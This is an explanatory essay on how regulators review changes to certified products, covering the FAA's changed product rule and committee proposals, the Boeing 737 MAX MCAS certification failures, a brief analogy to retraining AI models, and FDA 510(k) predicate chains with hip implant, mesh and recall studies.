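The US Congress ordered a review of these rules in 2020, after the two 737 MAX crashes. Regulators from several countries formed the International Authorities Working Group, which recommended changes, and in April 2024 the FAA set up its own committee to work out the details. All 25 voting members came from the industry that the rules restrict (manufacturers, equipment makers and trade associations), while regulators gave technical support. Twenty-three of the voting members endorsed the committee's report in December 2024, and the other two did not return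 their ballots.

The committee found that the existing guidance on substantial changes had led to inconsistent decisions. Sometimes people had failed to consider section 21.19 at all. For large airliners, it proposed that a change, or an accumulation of changes, should count as substantial when it triggers at least three of five characteristics:

| Characteristic | Examples of what triggers it |
|---|---|
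| Main configuration or construction | Wings moved from low to high; engines moved from tail to wings; all-metal airframe replaced by all-composite |
| Airframe | More than 40% change in fuselage length, 20% in circumference, or 30% in the area of the wing or either tail surface; more than 5 degrees in wing sweep |
| Systems | Accumulated changes that extensively alter how critical systems fit together or how the crew works with the aircraft |
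| Propulsion | Engines that work on a different principle |
| Thrust or weight | More than 45% change in thrust, maximum take-off weight or both |

The committee would put these figures in guidance, which the FAA can revise more easily than a regulation.

The FAA's committee rejects a single limit on thrust or weight because the same percentage increase can require very different amounts of redesign. Such a limit would be simpler and, the committee concedes, might be more consistent. More thrust on its own affects performance, some handling qualities and the loads on the structure, but most of the earlier evidence still applies. Airbus's single-aisle airliners grew by about 30 per cent in weight and thrust with little other change beyond a longer fuselage. The Cessna 560XL, a business jet, grew by up to 87 per cent, with a fuselage and wingspan about 20 per cent longer. According to the committee,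 neither aircraft needed anything close to a complete re-examination.

A low limit would therefore require a full review of aircraft that had changed little, while a limit of, say, 200 per cent would exempt aircraft that needed one. The working group also raised the problem of fairness, since one manufacturer may have to redesign much of its aircraft to add the same weight that another allowed for in its first model, for example by making the structure strong enough for heavier variants. The committee also expects any single figure to become outdated as technology changes.

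These are good reasons not to rely on one number, but the proposed test has its own weaknesses. The committee's list of past modifications illustrates one of them. It includes an unnamed airliner that is 41 per cent longer than the version it started from, with 40 per cent more wing area, 109 per cent more thrust and 66 per cent more weight. The airliner also has new electronic cockpit displays, computer-controlled engines and some electronically controlled wing surfaces. The committee classes the change as not substantial, because it counts length and wing area as one characteristic and thrust and weight as another, and treats the systems changes as gradual improvements that did not alter the architecture.

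The committee set the thresholds partly by looking at past projects. For example, it judged that an 18 per cent increase in fuselage length had no substantial effect but that a 41 per cent increase did, and it set the limit at 40. These projects mostly show what the old practice allowed, so they are weak evidence of where the limit should be. The new test would still be somewhat stricter than the old practice, since three of the 37 real or hypothetical changes to large aeroplanes that the committee lists as not substantial trigger three characteristics.

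### Three increases of 15 per cent

Suppose a manufacturer makes an airliner 15 per cent longer and 15 per cent heavier, and then does the same to each of the next two variants. If the original has a length and weight of 100 units each, the figures develop like this:

| Version | Length and weight | Compared with predecessor | Compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | | |
| First variant | 115 | +15% | +15% |
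| Second variant | 132 | +15% | +32% |
| Third variant | 152 | +15% | +52% |

The total increase is 52 per cent, not 45, because the second and third increases apply to an aircraft that has already grown (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 = 1.52). No variant comes near a threshold when compared with its predecessor, but the third exceeds both the 40 per cent limit for length and the 45 per cent limit for weight when compared with the original, so two characteristics apply.

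If the wings, engine positions and type of engine have stayed the same, the decision depends on changes to the aircraft's systems. Perhaps the first variant received a new autopilot, the second new displays and the third a new flight-control computer. If reviewers conclude that these changes combined have extensively altered how the critical systems work together, the third variant needs a new type certificate. If they consider them three ordinary upgrades, the manufacturer can keep amending the old one. This characteristic has no percentage threshold, so the result still depends on the kind of judgement that caused inconsistency before the new thresholds were introduced.

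The manufacturer would need a review in either case. A longer fuselage is usually a significant change, so the latest standards would apply to it and to the areas it affects, unless an exception applies. But parts the FAA considers unaffected could meet the original aircraft's standards instead.

### Which version to measure from

A regulator would notice the problem in the 15 per cent example only by comparing the third variant with the original. According to the FAA's committee, people have generally applied section 21.19 by comparing a new variant with its predecessor, the baseline product. The international working group says the rule was always meant to work differently. It wants regulators to compare new variants with a fixed **reference type design**, aviation's term for a reference version, which is either the original aircraft or a later variant that has had a full review.

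The working group would let a later variant become the reference only if the whole aircraft met every standard in effect when the manufacturer applied. It reasons that the safety benefit comes from checking the entire aircraft against rules that reflect what regulators now know about hazards, and that a variant with exceptions has missed part of that check.

The committee generally opposes using a reference other than the baseline product. Some aircraft already in production would be over the limit as soon as the rule took effect, and almost any further change, even one that improved safety, could then require a new certificate. A new certificate can also bring stricter limits on noise, emissions and fuel use, so a manufacturer might drop a safety improvement because the aircraft couldn't meet a noise limit written for new designs. The committee adds that a ban on exceptions would discourage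 companies from volunteering for a complete examination before they had to.

If the FAA adopts the idea anyway, the committee wants a type certificate to allow several references. In the example, the manufacturer could put the second variant through a full review and have the FAA recognise it as a new reference. The third variant would then be only 15 per cent larger than its reference and would not trigger another full review. Separate branches of an aircraft family could also each have their own reference.

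Moving the reference in this way is reasonable, because a reference is supposed to be an aircraft that somebody has examined in full. It also gives manufacturers a reason to pay for full reviews. But the committee would accept a reference that met some older standards instead of the newer ones, provided the design achieved the newer standards' safety objectives. That could be harmless for one requirement with a well-understood substitute, but with many such exceptions, later reviewers would treat an aircraft as fully re-examined when parts of it had never met the current rules.

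The committee's draft of section 21.19 would also exempt design changes that correct an unsafe condition or otherwise improve safety, changes needed to meet environmental rules, and conversions for special uses such as firefighting. Aircraft already near or over the limit could grow by up to another 10 per cent in each measured characteristic. Exempting safety improvements addresses the committee's strongest objection to a fixed reference. But the draft's last exemption covers any other change the FAA finds acceptable, and a regulator under commercial pressure could use it to exempt almost any change.

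### The 2026 addendum

In July 2025 the FAA asked the committee to define its terms more clearly. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (8 July 2026) offers a compromise on the reference type design. The manufacturer would have to document that the whole aircraft complies with a certification basis "acceptable to the FAA", and one certificate could still have several reference designs. The foreign regulators still insisted on an agreed edition of the standards with no exceptions.

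Part of the remaining disagreement concerns deadlines. An application to change an airliner stays valid for five years, and many significant changes take longer. The manufacturer must then choose a later application date, which can make newer standards apply. A variant that met every current standard when work began could fail to qualify as a reference because the project ran late. The committee therefore wants the standards for a reference to no longer depend on the application date, which seems fair as long as the regulator limits how old those standards can be.

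The addendum also rewords the test for a substantial change, which may have a larger effect than the committee suggests. The FAA's existing guidance calls for a new certificate when "most of the existing substantiation" no longer applies to the changed aircraft. The committee would raise this to "nearly all" of the compliance data needing to be re-established. It would also replace "investigation of compliance" with "demonstration of compliance", to avoid confusion with the work of investigating affected areas. But the working group had argued that an old finding that reviewers need to re-evaluate should count towards the total even if they then reuse it. Under the new wording, a manufacturer could argue that reused data don't count. An aircraft that needed 70 per cent of its evidence replaced would probably count as substantially changed under the existing test but not under the new one.

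The committee would also apply section 21.19 only to changes already graded as significant, whereas its 2024 draft covered all major changes. Suppose the third variant in the example had triggered two characteristics, and a modest systems upgrade a few years later triggered the third. The FAA could require a new certificate only if it graded that upgrade as significant. Earlier changes count towards that grade, but under the committee's 2024 method they count only if they were made since the affected area last had a significant change or an update to its standards.

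Another proposal would stop the FAA from considering newer safety standards when it decides whether a change is significant. The committee wants the grade to depend on the aircraft alone, which would make it easier to predict. But the FAA deliberately made newer standards part of the decision in 2000. If regulators have tightened the rules for an area since the last approval, they may have learned that an assumption behind that approval was wrong, so a modest change there deserves more attention. The older reasoning is more convincing, because the grade is meant to help reviewers find outdated evidence.

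On 17 August 2026 the eCFR still contained the instruction to consider newer standards. Even if the FAA adopts the committee's draft of section 21.19, the new rule would exempt every application filed in the first five years after it takes effect.

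## Tracing what a change affects: the Boeing 737 MAX

After grading a change, reviewers have to work out which unchanged parts of the system it affects. If they miss a part, nobody tests it. This happened with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved as a variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Two of these airliners then crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

In both crashes, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. MCAS was new to the 737, but the false readings that triggered it came from a type of sensor that Boeing had carried over from the previous model.

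### From larger engines to new software

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main competitor, launched an airliner with engines that promised up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency. Boeing had been planning an entirely new aircraft to replace the 737. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, recounts how Boeing decided in 2011 to put new engines on the existing 737 instead. This would be quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and American Airlines, which had bought only Boeing aircraft for more than a decade, was about to order hundreds from Airbus.

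But the 737 sits low, because Boeing designed it when passengers often boarded by stairs and ground crews loaded luggage by hand. The engines on the previous model, the 737 NG, already hung only 17 inches above the ground, so Boeing mounted the larger engines further forward and higher up, and lengthened the nose landing gear by about 8 inches.

The new position changed how the aircraft handled at a high **angle of attack**, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In one test manoeuvre, a tight turn at high speed, the control column resisted less as pilots pulled it back, but US regulations require a smooth response. Boeing first tried adding small metal vanes to the wings. When that didn't solve the problem, it added MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser (the movable surface at the tail) to push the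 nose down and restore the resistance.

Boeing had traced how the engines affected the aerodynamics and the feel of the controls, but it did much less to trace the effects of the software it added in response.

### How MCAS grew

In early 2016, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover these conditions, and senior managers approved the redesign on 30 March, about a year before certification.

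| | First design | After March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds | High only | High and low |
| Trigger | High angle of attack together with the forces of a tight turn | At low speed, a high angle of attack without those forces |
| Largest movement of the stabiliser each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |
| Time to reach it at 0.27 degrees a second | About 2 seconds | About 9 seconds |
| System safety assessment covers it | Yes | No |

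The figures for the stabiliser limits come from the House committee. The change of trigger was at least as important as the higher limit, because after the redesign a false angle-of-attack reading alone was enough to activate MCAS in ordinary flight. The first design should have prevented this, because it also required the aircraft to be turning hard.

Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it didn't update the safety assessment, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Boeing's engineers also didn't regard MCAS as new, partly because the company had already used it on a military tanker. But the tanker's version had three protections that the MAX version lacked. It took readings from at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation,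 and let the pilots stop it by pulling back on the column.

Another analysis, meant to trace how failures in one system affect others, should have caught the problem. Boeing examined only the worst combination of angle-of-attack sensor failures, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives false readings. It had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it saw no need to repeat the analysis after adding MCAS. This left out the case in which only one sensor fails and gives false readings, which had been less serious on the older aircraft and was now much more dangerous.

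### What Boeing told the FAA

Boeing wanted pilots of the 737 NG to be able to switch to the MAX without training in a simulator, which would save airlines money. The FAA has five levels of training, A to E, for pilots who move between related aircraft. Boeing's target was level B, which pilots can complete with lectures or a computer course and a test. In May 2013 the chief project engineer listed an effect of MCAS among the threats to that target.

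A few weeks later, Boeing staff recorded that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They agreed to keep using the name MCAS internally but to describe it to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also moves the stabiliser. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA approved the plan.

About three hours after managers approved the more powerful MCAS in March 2016, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign. The House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot knew about it.

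Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. It told the committee that it had repeatedly described the system to regulators as new, had told them it had been extended to low speeds, and had flown the final version with FAA staff on board. Much of this may be true. The technical review found that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that Boeing had scattered the information among documents and given it to groups that didn't work together. The papers submitted for approval would not have shown FAA engineers which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

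MCAS had little prominence in the paperwork for the changed product rule. The *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), by five experts whom the US Transportation Secretary appointed to review the FAA's certification process, reproduces Boeing's list of 12 significant changes to the aircraft. The list starts with the engines and has no separate entry for MCAS, which falls under item 11, "System revisions".

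The FAA had also delegated much of the work to Boeing's own authorised staff. It initially kept 58 of the 93 certification plans, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House committee. The Special Committee calls this shift typical of a large project, as regulators grow more comfortable with a design. Delegating more over time is reasonable if the design has stopped changing, but the FAA delegated the main safety documents on MCAS between late 2016 and early 2017, after Boeing had made the system more powerful without updating the assessment. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's delegated organisation had about 1,500.

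### One sensor and two crashes

Every MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose. MCAS used only one of them on any flight, alternating between the two. These sensors stick out, so birds and ground equipment can damage them. FAA data contained at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed attention.

In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. The following June a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his attempts to trim the aircraft (to set the stabiliser so that the aircraft would hold its attitude without constant pressure on the column). Engineers discussed false sensor readings and repeated activation, and one wrote that MCAS would shut down immediately if the readings were faulty. They decided that MCAS didn't need a redesign.

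Under FAA guidance, the failure of one part should not be able to cause a catastrophe. Boeing gave a false activation of MCAS a lower rating, "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than one in 10 million. To meet this figure, Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by one in 1,000, the assumed chance that the aircraft would be in an unusual part of its flight range at the time. The system then needed a failure rate of only one in 10,000 (1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000). The technical review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure is meant to help choose flight tests, and that using it this way isn't standard practice. The figure also offers little reassurance if the failure can kill people during an ordinary climb.

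On 28 October 2018, after a mechanic fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX in Indonesia, a false reading activated MCAS in flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit realised what was happening and told the crew to cut electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not that the crew had used the cut-off switches.

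The next morning a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX began giving false readings soon after take-off. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board.

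### The four-second assumption

Boeing's safety case relied on the pilots. If MCAS activated wrongly, the company expected them to treat it as a runaway stabiliser, a known failure with a standard procedure, and to respond correctly within four seconds. FAA guidance often allows one second to recognise a failure and three to react. The calculation is simple:

0.27 degrees per second × 4 seconds = 1.08 degrees

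Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds and judged that they could easily overcome a movement of about 1 degree. Under the first design, the assumption about response time hardly mattered, because MCAS would have reached its 0.6-degree limit and stopped after about two seconds even if the pilots did nothing. After the redesign, MCAS could run for five seconds beyond those four, which made an assumption much older than the redesign critical to the aircraft's safety.

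The evidence for that assumption was poor. The technical review found no studies supporting the FAA's figures. The three-second reaction time dates from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. The guidance is also meant for test pilots, who know which failure to expect. In FAA studies, private pilots sometimes took many minutes to recognise and respond to a malfunction. NASA found that qualified airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance assumes, even when they expected the event. Yet a manufacturer had to justify its assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

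In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". In aviation, this term usually means the loss of the aircraft and many deaths. An engineer asked whether to raise the hazard rating, in case some pilots failed to recognise the problem quickly enough. Boeing mentioned the slow reaction in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA.

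The real emergency was also much more confusing than a runaway stabiliser. The same false reading that activated MCAS made the control column shake, as it does before a stall, and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing hadn't tested how pilots would respond to all of this at once. It also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because the crew would fully correct the stabiliser each time. If they corrected only part of the movement, the uncorrected part would add up with each activation.

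Pilots who cut the electric power too early then had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, which becomes harder to turn as the aircraft speeds up and the stabiliser moves further from its correct position. Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the force needed to turn this wheel.

### Changes assessed one at a time

The technical review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. It also found that the process worked for discrete changes but did not deal adequately with cumulative effects, the integration of systems, or human factors (how people work with the equipment).

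The rule was intended to make reviewers start with the whole aircraft and assume that a change affected all of it unless someone showed otherwise. Boeing instead worked from the bottom up, presenting each change with the areas it affected and showing that each met the relevant regulations. Many of its risk analyses also stopped at the subsystem level, so nobody had to consider the combined effect of the sensor, MCAS, the warnings and the crew.

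Before certification, the FAA raised a concern that the many small differences between the two models might together require more than level B training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for counting them together and that the FAA's guidance didn't require it. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016.

The guidance of the time would have made it hard to grade the aircraft differently. It dealt mainly with large structural changes and did not treat changes in software or in the crew's role as substantial. FAA staff had no doubt that the MAX could keep the 737's certificate. The rules also didn't clearly define key terms, including "affect" in "areas affected by the change".

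The finding most useful outside aviation is the technical review's recommendation that reviewers examine "areas affecting a change" as well as changed parts and affected areas. MCAS depended on the angle-of-attack sensors, but Boeing had not changed the sensors, and MCAS did not alter how they worked. Under the rules, they were therefore neither a changed part nor an affected area, and a reviewer could follow the procedure correctly and leave them out.

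Suppose the gas heater's casing holds an old temperature sensor that controls only a display, and the company adds a thermostat that uses the same sensor to control the gas. The sensor is no more likely to fail than before, but a failure that would once have only displayed the wrong number can now leave the burner on. An inspector who asks only what the thermostat affects will look at the gas valve, and must also ask what the thermostat depends on to find the sensor.

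This adds work, but much less than a full review. Reviewers can list the inputs to the changed part and ask what the part will do if any of them is missing or wrong. For MCAS, they would have reached the angle-of-attack sensor almost immediately.

### Would a new type certificate have prevented the crashes?

In nearly all its interviews, the Special Committee asked whether a new type certificate would have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and it reports that the experts consistently said no. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the committee describes its approach as collaborative rather than investigative, and it interviewed Boeing and FAA staff, among others, who had reason to defend certifying the MAX without a new type certificate.

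Still, there are good reasons to doubt that a new certificate would have been enough. MCAS was a change, so the limited review already covered it. The guidance on reaction times would have been the same for a new aircraft, and a new application wouldn't have made Boeing update a safety assessment it thought was complete. Boeing's 787 was an entirely new design, and regulators grounded it in January 2013 after two battery incidents. Accident investigators found flawed safety assumptions and inadequate FAA oversight in that case too.

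A new certificate might have helped in other ways. The sensors would have been part of the review from the start, and the cockpit alerts would have had to meet current standards throughout. Boeing had argued for exceptions to the newer alerting standard partly on the grounds that differences from the NG might confuse pilots. Boeing was assuming that MAX pilots already knew the NG, but Air Canada had never bought an earlier 737, and the Ethiopian Airlines first officer had gone straight to the MAX. A new certificate would probably also have made it harder to promise airlines such short training, which would have weakened the motive for playing down MCAS.

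The House committee argues that two crashes of an aircraft that complied with the rules prove that the regulatory system is "fundamentally flawed". Its evidence supports that conclusion, but much of it concerns information that didn't reach the right people, a problem that a different certificate wouldn't have fixed. According to the technical review, FAA engineers would probably have demanded a separate analysis if they had known the details of MCAS. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface pilots use to raise the nose.

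A new certificate would therefore have made the crashes less likely, but a limited review that properly traced the effects of the change could have prevented them at lower cost. Even the Special Committee, which defends the certification system overall, wanted reviewers to examine how changed parts interact with the rest of the aircraft and to check old assumptions before reusing them.

### The rules since 2020

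The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once for each event, and pilots have to train in a simulator.

The following month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical new design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. These requirements address much of what went wrong with MCAS, but they depend on the manufacturer recognising which information matters.

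The law also set a deadline of December 2022, after which the FAA could not certify an airliner whose crew alerts did not meet the current standard. Two further variants, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, were going to miss it. Congress exempted them but required two improvements to the whole MAX fleet. One calculates the angle of attack from other flight data, as a check on the two physical sensors. The other lets pilots silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

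The FAA issued an amended type certificate for the MAX 7 in August 2026 and for the MAX 10 in October 2026. The MAX 10's approval set the deadlines for the improvements. New MAX aircraft must have the improvements from October 2027, and airlines must retrofit earlier ones by October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash. Both variants are still on the type certificate that the FAA first issued in 1967.

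### Unchanged parts around a retrained model

A post-training refresh also leaves parts of the system around the model unchanged, such as its memory, search tool and safety filters. Some of these are still affected areas. For example, a filter that recognises harmful answers by their wording may work less well if the new model words them differently.

Some unchanged parts of a system affect how the changed part behaves, as the sensors affected MCAS. Suppose a developer retrains an assistant to act on its saved notes about a user without asking for confirmation, and one note in 500 is wrong. The memory system and its error rate stay the same. But when a note contains a wrong address, the new model sends a private document to a stranger, where the old model would have asked the user, who could have corrected it. The new model will pass tests that use accurate notes, and tests of the memory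 system will show no change. A reviewer has to give the new model a wrong note and see what it does to find the fault.

Reviewers could use the record of the approved configuration to list every input that gives the model information or instructions. They would test the refreshed model with each input missing, outdated or false, and then with the same fault repeated over a long task. They would still have to treat the whole model as affected, because its behaviours share the same weights. They would also have to test separate training changes together in case they interact.

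A developer may also make an assumption like the four-second one, accepting some bad answers because it expects users to notice and correct them. Its own testers are a poor guide to whether users will, because testers are looking for mistakes. The developer should measure how often ordinary users catch a bad answer when nobody has told them to expect one, and measure it again after any refresh that lets the model do more before a person checks its work.

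## Choosing the version to compare with: medical devices and the 510(k) chain

Once reviewers know what a change affects, they have to decide which earlier version to test the new one against. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) bases most of its medical device decisions on this kind of comparison. A company can sell a new device if it shows that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. The next company can then compare its own product with that new device. After five decades, some devices are linked to dozens of earlier ones in this way, and researchers have traced several of these chains.

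### Substantial equivalence

The US Congress gave the FDA authority over medical devices in 1976 and divided them into three classes. Class I covers low-risk products such as toothbrushes, class II moderate-risk ones such as infusion pumps, and class III the most dangerous. A class III device is supposed to go through premarket approval, a full review that requires clinical data from the manufacturer. Most other devices that need a review take a shorter route, known as 510(k) after a section of the law. According to *Beyond the 510(k)*, about 99 per cent of the more than 155,000 devices the FDA has let onto the market since 1976 took this route.

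The applicant names at least one **predicate**, an earlier legally marketed device, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. Under the test described in *Harmonizing Safety and Speed* (Zhalechian, Saghafian and Robles, 2024), the two devices must have the same intended use, and if their technological characteristics differ, the new device must be as safe and effective as the predicate. Applicants rarely need a clinical trial. They mostly submit laboratory tests, and sometimes animal tests, to show that the device meets its specifications and that the body tolerates its materials.

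A predicate can be a device that was on sale before 28 May 1976, one that the FDA has moved from class III to a lower class, or one that itself came through the 510(k) route. The last option allows chains. If device B is equivalent to A, and C is equivalent to B, the FDA can clear C without anyone comparing it with A, which may be a product from 1970 that no regulator ever examined. In the gas heater example, inspectors had reviewed version 1 as a whole, but a 510(k) clearance can be a derivative approval where no device in the chain ever had a full review. This is why the US Supreme Court observed in 1996 that the process is "focused on equivalence, not safety".

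### When a changed device needs a new filing

A company that changes its own cleared device doesn't always have to go back to the FDA. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), it must file a new 510(k) if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to the device's intended use. Because of the word "could", a company that identifies a possible significant effect must file even if all its tests go well.

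The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) advises that a company probably has to file even when a change is meant to make a device significantly safer. This is compatible with the aviation committee's proposal to exempt safety improvements from the test for a substantial change, because that exemption would spare an aircraft a full review, while the FDA asks only for a limited one. A limited review is reasonable because a safety fix can introduce a new fault.

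The guidance turns the regulation into flowcharts, with separate ones for changes to labels, to engineering and performance, and to materials. Every path ends in either a new 510(k) or "documentation". These are some of its examples:

| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Single-use device relabelled as reusable | New 510(k) | Reuse can alter performance and risk |
| Reusable device relabelled as single-use | Documentation | The earlier review already covered a first use |
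| Prescription device sold over the counter | New 510(k) | Untrained users may need different instructions |
| Catheter switched to a material from the company's other catheter, with the same processing, patient contact and performance | Documentation | Existing evidence covers the material |
| The same switch, but with different processing | New 510(k) | Processing can change how the body reacts |
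| Titanium dental implant etched with acid for the first time | New 510(k) | Acid residue is a new risk |

For software, the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) asks four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? If so, the company probably doesn't need to file.
2. Does it only return the software to the specification that the FDA last cleared? Again, probably no filing.
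3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the existing safeguards don't control, or does it require new safeguards against such harm? If so, the company probably has to file.
4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its medical job? If so, the company probably has to file.

The software guidance also warns that changes are more likely to have unintended effects in code whose modules have no clear boundaries. A language model is an extreme case, because all its behaviours share the same weights. A company that retrained the model inside a medical chatbot would find it hard to answer no to the last two questions.

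If a company decides not to file, it writes a "letter to file", an internal memo that describes the change, compares the new device with the last cleared version and explains the decision. The FDA doesn't accept a completed flowchart as an explanation, but it normally sees the memo only if an inspector asks for it. A device company can make this decision alone, whereas the FAA checks an aircraft manufacturer's grading. Filing also takes the device company time and money.

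The FDA is stricter about which version the company must compare with. Each time a company changes a device, it should compare the result with the version in its most recent clearance, not the one it sold last month. Suppose the FDA cleared a portable pump with a 48-hour battery, and five later changes each shortened battery life by two hours. The fifth memo has to compare 38 hours with 48. Once the combined effect is large enough, the company should file a new 510(k). It should also judge simultaneous changes both separately and together, which Boeing had argued against for the 737 MAX.

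Comparing a device with its last cleared version prevents drift between filings, but the device can still drift over a series of filings. The FDA cleared that last version by comparing it with something else, so it isn't a true reference version. Once the pump company files again and gets clearance, the 38-hour battery becomes the starting point for later comparisons.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

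In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip made by DePuy, in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. Metal-on-metal hips were in class III, but the law temporarily let some class III devices use the 510(k) route, so DePuy did not have to run a clinical study. Congress told the FDA in 1990 to set a schedule for ending this temporary arrangement, and the agency still hadn't finished in December 2012.

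*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the ASR XL hip back through 95 devices and more than five decades. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, describes two weaknesses the researchers found (*Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers*, 2013). First, the ASR XL resembled earlier hips in its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and, roughly, the size of its ball, but no earlier hip had combined all three, which the researchers call a "split predicate". Second, the chain ended in three pre-1976 hips that had long been out of use because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than other hip patients.

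In 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that about 13 per cent of ASR XL hips needed repeat surgery within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy had withdrawn the device from Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", and it began a worldwide recall in August 2010. The problem extended beyond one company. *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012) reports that more than 500,000 patients in the United States received metal-on-metal hips, and that one type failed in nearly half of cases within six years.

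DePuy needed to compare the ASR XL with the ordinary hip replacements that surgeons were using in 2008. Comparing it directly with the oldest devices in its 510(k) chain would not have solved this problem, because those were bad hips. In the Australian registry, the comparison with ordinary hip replacements showed a higher rate of repeat surgery for the ASR XL after only nine months.

### Mesh for a different part of the body

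Surgeons use transvaginal mesh, a synthetic net, to support pelvic organs that have slipped out of place. Heneghan, Goldacre and colleagues (2017), in *Trials of transvaginal mesh devices for pelvic organ prolapse*, traced the clearances of 61 such devices to two products. One was Mersilene Mesh, which surgeons had used for hernias since 1954 and the FDA cleared in 1985. The other was the ProteGen Sling of 1996, which its maker later took off the market.

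The researchers found no clinical trial evidence in the applications for any of the 61 devices. They then looked for the first randomised trial of each product they could match to a clearance. None was published before the clearance, and the median delay was five years, with the longest 14. The material had changed as well as the part of the body where the mesh was implanted. The ProteGen Sling was polyester, while newer meshes are typically polypropylene, which can shrink considerably after implantation. CTV News' *Inadequate surgical mesh regulation put women at risk* reports that the researchers thought this difference should have ruled out a claim of equivalence.

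In 2012, after reports of serious complications, the FDA issued 119 orders requiring manufacturers to study their meshes. In 79 cases the company stopped selling the device instead, and in 26 it changed the device's stated use so that the order no longer applied. By March 2017 the orders had led to seven studies, and none had reported results. For most of the meshes, nobody will know whether they did more good than harm. The FDA moved mesh for prolapse into class III in January 2016, so new products now need premarket approval.

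### Recalls in the family tree

Researchers studied the hip and the mesh because those devices had failed, so the two cases can't tell us how often long chains end badly. Larger studies have looked for patterns in recalls. The FDA puts a recall in class I if the fault could well cause serious harm or death, and in class II if the harm is probably temporary or reversible. (These recall classes are separate from the three classes of device.)

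In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) examined 156 devices that had class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 had relied on a predicate that also had a class I recall. They also found that devices descended from recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a later class I recall as devices descended from similar predicates with no such recall, with a margin of error from 3.6 to 11.4.

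That figure counts against a law that lets companies cite recalled products, but the type of device may explain part of it. Infusion pumps, for example, are complicated and can kill if they fail, and a new pump will naturally cite an old one. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it. The study also misses some serious failures because it counts only class I recalls. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011), for example, lists the recall of DePuy's hip as class II.

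*Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices* (Everhart and colleagues, 2023) counted both classes across 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4 per cent had been recalled. Fewer than 1 per cent of devices cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls, but their recall rate was 9.3 percentage points higher than that of devices citing predicates with none. Devices that cited more predicates also had somewhat more recalls, which fits the split-predicate problem.

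More surprisingly, devices whose newest predicate was older were slightly less likely to be recalled. We would expect the opposite if old predicates were the main danger. A likely explanation is that an older predicate has been in use longer, so its faults have had more time to appear. But we can't infer from a predicate's age how many steps lie behind it, so we can learn little about long chains from this result.

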